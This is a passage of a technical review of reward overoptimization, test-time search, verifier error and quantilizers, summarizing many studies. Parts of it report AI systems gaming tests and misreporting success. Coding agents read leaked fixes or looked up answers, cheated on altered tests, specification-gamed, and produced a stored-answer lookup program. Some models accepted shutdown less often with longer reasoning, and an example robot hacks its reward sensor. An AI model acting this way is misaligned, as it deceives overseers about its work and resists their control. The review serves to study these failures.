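The difference in scale can be enormous. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later found that the first round of reinforcement learning broke down severely beyond about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ samples to get that far. At that distance, the gap formula from the example would give a deduction of about 27 standard deviations, which is useless as a guide to those runs. The two studies used different models, but that cannot account for such a large difference.

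Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold peak. A team that uses both methods should calibrate a separate margin for each.

### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, and a smaller β allows more movement. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient in Gao and colleagues' laws.)

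Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which have no separate reward model for the language model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. As the allowed KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

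Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. These data therefore support a rise and fall in d but don't show which formula is right.

Even with β fixed, the amount of optimization changed during training. In the runs with looser constraints, the win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. A developer who sets β once and trains on all the data may go well past the peak win rate.

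Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of those two answers. A model that gives each of them half its probability minimizes the loss, but so does a model that puts all its probability on the third answer, which nobody rated. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the training objective leaves similar freedom.

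### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also keep correcting the reward model instead of enlarging the margin. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), they collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The answers that the old reward model scored too highly then become training data for the new one.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict if a developer divided the total distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across stages. The final gold score is then

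R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, this curve peaks k times as far from the starting model and k times as high as with one round, so four rounds would allow four times the gain. The researchers expected the formula to fail for large k, when each round becomes too short.

Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. Their language model had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The formula predicts a larger benefit if its assumptions hold indefinitely.

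The best procedure trained each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original version every time. When each round instead started from the previous round's model, the model overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula describes a model that continues from one round to the next but moves only a short distance in each. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps per round, so their result does not refute the formula. But it shows that a developer should not count on a new reward model to repair a language model that has already overoptimized.

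### Newer reward models and more data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tried up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They found that the highest gold score achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of log M, whereas Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of data.

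For the smallest proxy, this relation explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A straight line in M explained 57.1%, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The relation also held when random errors changed about a third of the preference labels.

They derive the relation from a model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K, its average gain is at most

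σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Two separate limits produce this bound. Selection within K nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of those would give.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the cap on KL divergence should grow in proportion to log(pM). For best-of-n, whose KL divergence grows with log n, this rule lets n grow in proportion to M, so a team that doubles its preference data could justify about twice as many samples. More computing power alone would not raise the cap.

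This advice has less support than the relation between data and peak score. The experiments measured the peak's height but did not test whether its location followed the rule. The theorem does not predict a fall in score beyond the cap, because it assumes the proxy is a correct posterior mean. The case for stopping at the cap depends on real reward models not meeting that assumption.

### Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide

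Better reward models allow more optimization, but Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give a reason not to base a cap on the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, at every size, than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story writer reached a higher peak when it trained with a verdict-only judge.

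One reasoning judge trained a better writer partway through its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than it did later, when it was 82.3% accurate. This counts against Gao and colleagues' tentative idea that equal validation loss means equal robustness, although the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

Writer size also seemed to matter more than in the 2022 experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer around step 130. These results don't directly conflict with the earlier ones, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, not by training step. But a team that switched to a larger writer and kept the same number of steps could train past the peak.

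Caution also had a downside in these experiments. Among the values of β that Raychev and colleagues tested with a verdict-only judge, the loosest constraint gave the highest gold rating, and the tightest gave by far the lowest. All these rankings depend on a gold judge that was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. A different judge chose the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

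### What human ratings confirm

All the gold scores so far came from models. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. The scores also don't show whether people's ratings follow the same curve as a gold model's.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested the beginning of the curve on existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They did not generate new text. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. Each item's weight is proportional to exp(t·r̂), where t sets the strength of optimization. For small t, the human rating rises by about t times the covariance between proxy score and human rating, while the KL divergence is about t²/2 times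 the variance of the proxy score. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of KL divergence at first, and the next correction is proportional to KL divergence itself:

gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL.

This is the best-of-n law with α = A and β = −B. This law follows mathematically from gentle reweighting for almost any proxy, so a good fit near the start is not evidence about what happens under heavy search.

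The formula predicted human ratings well on items that Choi and colleagues had held out. Including the second term reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset, although the improvement for stories was within the margin of error. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model, it achieved only about half the gain of ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence. This is another sign that KL divergence isn't comparable across optimizers.

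Their main tests stop at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats that best-of-2 reaches when scores do not tie. The human ratings therefore support the early part of the curve but do not test the later fall in quality.

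## Does wider or longer reasoning at test time call for more caution?

A language model that solves a problem in steps can search while it reasons. As in blockwise best-of-n, it generates several versions of each step, and a *verifier* scores them. The verifier is another learned reward, and might be a trained network, a second language model or a set of software tests. *Beam search* keeps the k highest-scoring partial solutions at every step, where k is the beam width.

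*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* points out that small errors in the verifier can add up over the course of an answer. If each selection keeps a correct solution 98% of the time, the solution will remain after 24 selections only about 62% of the time.

### The maximum useful beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ask when a team should stop widening the beam. They model the score of candidate i as

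Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where μᵢ is its true quality and εᵢ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is correct. The other n−1 are wrong and equally bad, and the correct one is better by a gap of Δ. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, but the best of the wrong ones gets the largest of n−1 draws, which for large n is worth about σ√(2 log(n−1)). Dalal and colleagues conclude that search helps only if the gap exceeds this selection bias:

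Δ > σ√(2 log(n−1)).

Solving for n gives the maximum useful pool of candidates,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

In their experiments, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so n = k² and the maximum beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. The last column of the table shows how often the correct candidate scores highest in a pool of 16, calculated with the same model.

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful pool | Maximum beam width | Chance that the top score of 16 is correct |
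|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 | 87% |

This is an argument for capping search, and only a better verifier raises the cap. Improving the verifier enough to raise Δ/σ from 2.33 to 3 makes the useful pool almost six times as big.

But in this model, search beyond n̂ can still do better than no search. A random pick from a pool of 16 with one correct candidate is right 6% of the time, and picking the highest score does better than that even at Δ/σ = 0.5. The success rate falls with n only because the model assumes that every added candidate is wrong. Suppose instead that 30% of candidates are correct at every n, and Δ/σ = 1. Picking the highest score is then right 30% of the time with one candidate, 70% with 16 and 92% with 1,024, although n̂ is below 3. Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as conservative and say that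 search may still help beyond it.

They tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a set of reasoning problems in ten subjects, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a model's text is under its own probabilities. The other was a *process reward model*, a network trained to estimate whether each step is correct. The table shows success rates in percent.

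| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The experiment stopped at width 4, where a single subject with one random seed took about a week on one GPU. It therefore did not reach the widths at which the formula predicts a decline for the better scorer. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, so the results fit the general idea but do not test the formula's numerical predictions.

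The losses under perplexity are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If the losses are real, noise alone cannot explain them, because selecting on pure noise amounts to picking at random and would leave accuracy flat. Perplexity would have to systematically favour worse steps, and the remedy would then be a different scorer or no search.

Dalal and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, subtracting the estimated selection bias from the best score. The deduction would grow with n, but like any uniform deduction, it would not change which candidate wins if applied to all of them. If it were applied only to the top candidate, the runner-up would often win for no good reason. The correction makes more sense for comparing the winner with a single answer that was not picked from several.

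### When more samples lower accuracy

For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, calculate exactly how best-of-n accuracy depends on the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts every answer that scores above some threshold. It then accepts a share T of the correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share F of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). Lowering the threshold raises both, and the *ROC curve* plots T against F. If the language model is right with probability π, the accuracy of best-of-n is

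1 − (1−π)·n·∫₀¹ [(1−π)(1−F) + π(1−T(F))]ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold, and everything after the first minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins.

If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls as n grows. A concave curve means that answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. The normal model above has this property, which is why accuracy kept rising in the example with 30% correct answers. The trick answers from the earlier section violate it, because the answers with the highest scores there are less likely to be correct. So with right-or-wrong answers, heavy search reduces accuracy only if some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than some lower-scoring ones.

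In the limit of large n, accuracy usually approaches

sπ/(sπ + 1 − π),

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left end. This slope is how much more often correct answers get the very highest scores than wrong answers do. With π = 0.3, accuracy tends to 81% if s = 10, stays at 30% if s = 1 and falls to 4% if s = 0.1.

A team can learn little about this slope from small samples. Dorner and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which several verifiers produced almost the same accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. They also prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, another verifier could match its accuracy arbitrarily closely up to any given number of samples and still end up at 0% or 100%. A team that somehow knew the curve was concave could rule out a later decline, but it still couldn't tell how much further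 accuracy would rise.

This counts against any fixed schedule for increasing the margin as n grows. A team that has tested with only 16 samples does not know whether 1,024 samples would need a larger margin, a smaller one or none.

### Resampling until something passes

Many systems do not rank answers at all. They draw answers until one passes a check. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted with probability s = a + f(1−p). (This s is not the slope above.) If the system submits a random accepted answer, and nothing when none passes, its success rate after N attempts is

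(a/s)(1 − (1−s)ᴺ),

as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 27% for one attempt, 64% for four and 79% for 16. It never exceeds a/s, which is also about 79%, because that is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Spending more compute on checking doesn't necessarily raise this ceiling. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar found that majority votes by real judges lowered the ceiling on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

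The formula never produces a decline on a single task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can, if wrong answers are heavily penalized. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this with short programming problems, using a weak set of tests as the verifier and a stronger set as the truth. A correct program earned 1 point. When a wrong program that passed the weak tests lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. These models are now old and weak, but the reason for the result is general. Programs for easy tasks pass early, so the tasks that remain after many failures are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false.

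Suppose half of all programming tasks are easy, with a 50% chance that each attempt is correct, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time. If the first ten attempts fail and the eleventh passes, it is correct only 18% of the time.

A correct Bayesian would therefore demand more evidence after many failures. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a correct posterior can ignore n, because the failures are evidence about the task and the size of the budget is not. A first attempt that passes deserves the same trust whether the system could have made 16 attempts or 1,024. A developer could cap the number of attempts or test late passes more strictly.

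Iyengar's own method uses a small pilot with correct labels to choose the number of samples and checks. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight, while every fixed rule he compared, such as always using more judges, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting.

### Exact checkers

A proof checker is the limiting case because it verifies every step of a formal proof mechanically. It has no false positives, so f = 0 and the ceiling is 100%. If a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, it has a 1.6% chance of finding one in 16 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. A proof found on the last attempt is as valid as one found on the first, so a larger n requires no margin for scoring error. The checker may time out on some valid proofs, but as Stroebl and colleagues note, the system can usually generate more.

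The formal statement may still be wrong. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If the statement is fixed and the system searches only for a proof, extra attempts cannot make the statement any worse. If the system also searches over programs, the statement becomes a proxy for what the developer wants, and a wider search is more likely to find a program that exploits the omission. Penalizing unusual proofs would not help, because the proof is valid, so the developer has to correct the statement.

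### One long chain of thought

Serial scaling uses the extra computing for one longer chain of thought. No external score is used to compare alternatives, so there is nothing to subtract a penalty from. The developer can still limit the length or check the final answer. Whether to limit the length depends on whether longer reasoning causes errors, which varies by model and task.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of nine models. One task described two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics and asked how many fruits there were. When the researchers requested more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In a separate test, they let the models choose how long to reason and ranked five answers to each question by reasoning length. When the question contained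 five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest. This second result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because a confused model may both reason longer and answer wrongly.

The researchers designed these tasks to expose such failures, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. On a version with irrelevant Python code, OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Longer reasoning led some models to put less weight on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this by correcting the estimate rather than adding a larger margin of caution.

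Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. The share of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as its reasoning got longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

Newer results are also mixed. *Reveree* (2026) varied the effort setting of agents that reverse-engineer software. Opus's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.448 at extra-high, while GPT-5's rose from 0.364 at the default setting to 0.436 at the highest. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models and found that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but failed on some that lower effort had solved. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. The team ran each agent task only once per setting, and a check with four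 runs per task suggested that chance could account for such reversals.

### Coding agents and flawed tests

Coding agents fall between these cases. An agent may take one long sequence of actions, but it can usually run tests along the way, and a test suite is a proxy for working software. More compute gives the agent more chances to find a way to pass the tests that the developer did not intend.

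Sun and colleagues report the clearest effect of effort. They had an agent fix real software, but the original test environment accidentally included the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of more effort had come from finding the answer instead of working it out. Under these restrictions, it still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 9.1% at low effort.

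The effect is weaker across a broader range of settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their developers did not want, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. All six models tested at different levels of reasoning effort did this more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also did it less often with more effort in at least one setting, and the two Claude models did it at or near their highest rate with no reasoning.

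More attempts can have a similar effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failures, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the normal version of the tasks from 80% to 83%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap persisted as an outer search kept generating and refining programs, and the worst cases often grew worse. In one run, the search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search chose this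 program for its higher visible score, so a smaller search that stopped at the compiler would have produced better software.

Many other results on test-gaming compare models and do not show what extra computing at test time does. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares how often different models cheat on programming problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that agents usually start honestly and begin searching a project's history for the answer once they stall, and that they do this more on hard problems. This suggests why longer runs might involve more cheating, but the paper compares models and problems, not compute budgets. The best-known figures from Zhong and colleagues also compare models at a fixed, medium effort. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, which is not an effect of search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement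 learning on reasoning tasks, and reported that the training raised gaming rates by 32% to 170%.

Letting an agent give up can work better than tightening its budget. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This is a fallback like the one described at the start, except that the agent decides when to use it. Better tests help less reliably. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

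## What do quantilizers imply about how hard to optimize?

The search that replaced a working compiler with a table of stored answers did so because it always kept the highest-scoring candidate. A *quantilizer* instead picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted reference policy's outputs, ranked by learned reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The trusted policy might be the distribution of actions a person would take in the same situation. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates this policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

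### The guarantee

Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action below the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so that they add up to 1. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets less.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, the average cost satisfies

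E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)·c(a)/q = E_P[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the trusted policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know how harmful each action is. The bound holds even in the worst case, where every harmful action scores high enough to be in the top fraction.

No policy with the same protection gets a higher expected learned reward than a quantilizer. If a policy Q keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution P, for every possible cost function, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for each action a, because the whole cost might fall on that action alone. A quantilizer maximizes expected learned reward under this limit by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

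The guarantee depends on what the learned reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, treats the true reward as the learned reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the trusted policy's true reward by k on average, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most k/q on average. But if the hidden part can also be positive, benefits can cancel out harms in the trusted policy's average. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The hidden part averages zero for the trusted policy, but a 0.5-quantilizer might choose only harmful actions and cause a hidden harm of 100 every time. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the trusted policy keeps any guarantee.

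### Choosing q and n

Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as under the reference policy, so its expected cost is at most n times that of the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound. Raising n from 16 to 1,024 loosens the bound 64-fold.

A quantilizer, such as Sriraman and Block's method from earlier, can use extra samples without loosening its bound on risk. The system draws N answers and picks at random from the best qN. If each draw has probability P(a) of producing answer a, the N draws contain N·P(a) copies of a on average. Each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the chance of returning a is at most P(a)/q for any N. Drawing more samples only locates the top fraction more precisely.

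The table applies this to the earlier example in which one answer in 1,000 is a trick that scores about 10 but is worth −5.

| Method | Chance of returning a trick | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| Random pick from the top 64 of 1,024 | 1.6% | 1.29 |
| Best of 1,024 | 64% | −2.4 |

A designer can calculate the smallest safe q from the risk they will accept. If one action in a million is disastrous under the trusted policy, the risk after selection is at most one in a million divided by q. With a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, q must be at least 0.001, and best-of-n may use at most 1,000 samples. Faster computers don't loosen these limits. Evidence that disasters are rarer would, but it is hard to collect, because a team would need about 3 million samples without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The limit also applies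 to each decision separately, so over a million decisions a 0.001-quantilizer could cause 1,000 disasters, compared with about one for the trusted policy.

For smaller harms, lowering q raises the learned reward but also the possible harm. Suppose learned rewards under the trusted policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the hidden harm k is 0.005. The top fraction q has an average learned reward of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true reward is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. This is 0.90 at q = 0.1 but only 0.495 at q = 0.01, which is no better than imitation. The best choice is q = √(2k), here 0.1, regardless of how much compute is available.

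### Choosing many times in a row

The case for tightening a limit is clearest when a system makes a sequence of choices. Suppose a system enters a six-digit code one digit at a time, and the trusted policy picks digits at random. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of the options at each step, which is a single digit. So it can enter one particular code every time, which the trusted policy would do once in a million attempts. Limiting each step to a factor of 10 therefore gives very little protection if that code turns off a safety system.

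Quantilizing each of T steps separately can make a sequence (1/q)ᵀ times more likely, while quantilizing whole plans once limits the factor to 1/q. In the example, the system would choose at random from the top 100,000 codes, so no code would have more than a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen.

A designer who quantilizes step by step needs to set q to R^(−1/T) at each step to hold the factor for the whole sequence at R. The table shows this for R = 1,000.

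| Steps | Fraction to choose from at each step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 60 | 89% |
| 600 | 99% |

With 600 steps, the system can do little more than avoid the worst 1% of options at each step. Quantilizing whole plans gains more learned reward from the same allowance. If a task has six independent steps whose learned rewards are standard normal, choosing from the top 0.1% of plans raises the total learned reward by 8.2 on average, while choosing from the top 32% at each step raises it by 6.8. But to quantilize whole plans, the system has to generate and score about 1,000 of them before it acts, and it has to predict where they lead.

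The per-step limit need not tighten if the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. The expected harm from each step is then at most 1/q times its usual level, and the same bound holds for the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to multi-step decision problems and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The six-digit code violates the independence assumption because no digit is harmful by itself. Relying on independence means assuming that the system cannot combine harmless steps into something harmful.

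### When the reward signal is corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is badly wrong in a few states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

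Let ρ be the share of states where the reward is corrupt. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that for every δ at least a share 1 − δ of the states reach it. At most ρ/(1 − δ) of the agent's options are then corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ(1 − ρ/(1 − δ)).

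This is highest at δ = 1 − √ρ, where it equals (1 − √ρ)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should set δ at about 0.97, and it loses at most 0.06 compared with a perfect agent.

Under the same conditions, a maximizer can lose almost everything, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the expected true reward but has no way to learn which states are corrupt. This is consistent with the earlier result that a correct Bayesian needs no extra margin, because that result averages over the prior, while this one concerns the worst environment. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

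They also ran a test on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
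| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Individual quantilizer runs varied widely because some still settled on the corrupt tile. The formula gives δ = 0.8 when one tile in 25 is corrupt, but that was the worst of the three thresholds on grids with one or two goals. High rewards are rare on those grids, which violates the assumption behind the formula.

Everitt and colleagues leave open when an agent could adjust δ itself as it learns about its environment. Their results suggest why this is hard. With one goal tile, raising δ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the observed reward from 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced the true reward from 0.38 to 0.05. An agent that tuned δ by its observed reward would have raised δ and so lowered its true reward.

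If the agent can check a state's reward from other states, it may not need a threshold, because it can correct its estimate instead of adding a margin. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

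Carey's experiments were less encouraging. He collected human demonstrations of three simulated tasks and trained networks to imitate only those with the highest proxy scores. These quantilizers achieved more true reward than reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee limits the harm from errors in the proxy, but it does not ensure any improvement over imitation, and a trained network only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

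### Can the trusted policy be trusted?

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If 1% of that policy's actions are disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose only disastrous actions. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would choose the right q. They compare q to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the trick-answer example, the average true value is about 1.4 at q = 0.02 and 1.2 at q = 0.01. It drops to −1.3 at q = 0.002 and −5 at q = 0.001, where every answer in the top fraction is a trick.

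Demski and Garrabrant also note that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. MIRI discusses a similar worry, that a system designed to accept good-enough results might build a maximizer to get them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid building a maximizer if the trusted policy treats that as bizarre. The guarantee implies that a quantilizer builds a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy would, but it doesn't limit what the maximizer does afterwards.

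In practice, the trusted policy is often a model trained to imitate people, and the guarantee then applies to the model instead of the people. If people would never take some action but the model gives it a probability of one in a million, a 0.001-quantilizer might take it one time in a thousand.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that even an ideal imitator has this problem in novel situations. Their imitator considers every computer program that might predict people's actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. One of these programs might have predicted people well, and another might be the same program with an added instruction to pursue the highest reward once some event E has happened. If E has never happened, both have made the same predictions, so the data give no evidence for one over the other.

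Suppose the added instruction takes 20 bits. The altered program then has about a millionth of the original's weight, however many demonstrations the imitator has seen. An agent under a KL cap could wait for E and then get near-maximal reward at a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. More training data rules out the simplest choices of E, because those events will already have happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly, so more demonstrations would justify loosening the cap by almost nothing.

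An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of this argument. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The experiment capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, after which silence was a predictable pattern and added almost none. A language model that compared transcripts preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

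When the conversation was longer but the cap on total KL divergence stayed the same, silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with a cap of 10 nats, and more frequent with a cap of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting total KL divergence instead of KL divergence per token, for much the same reason that quantilizers need a limit on whole plans.

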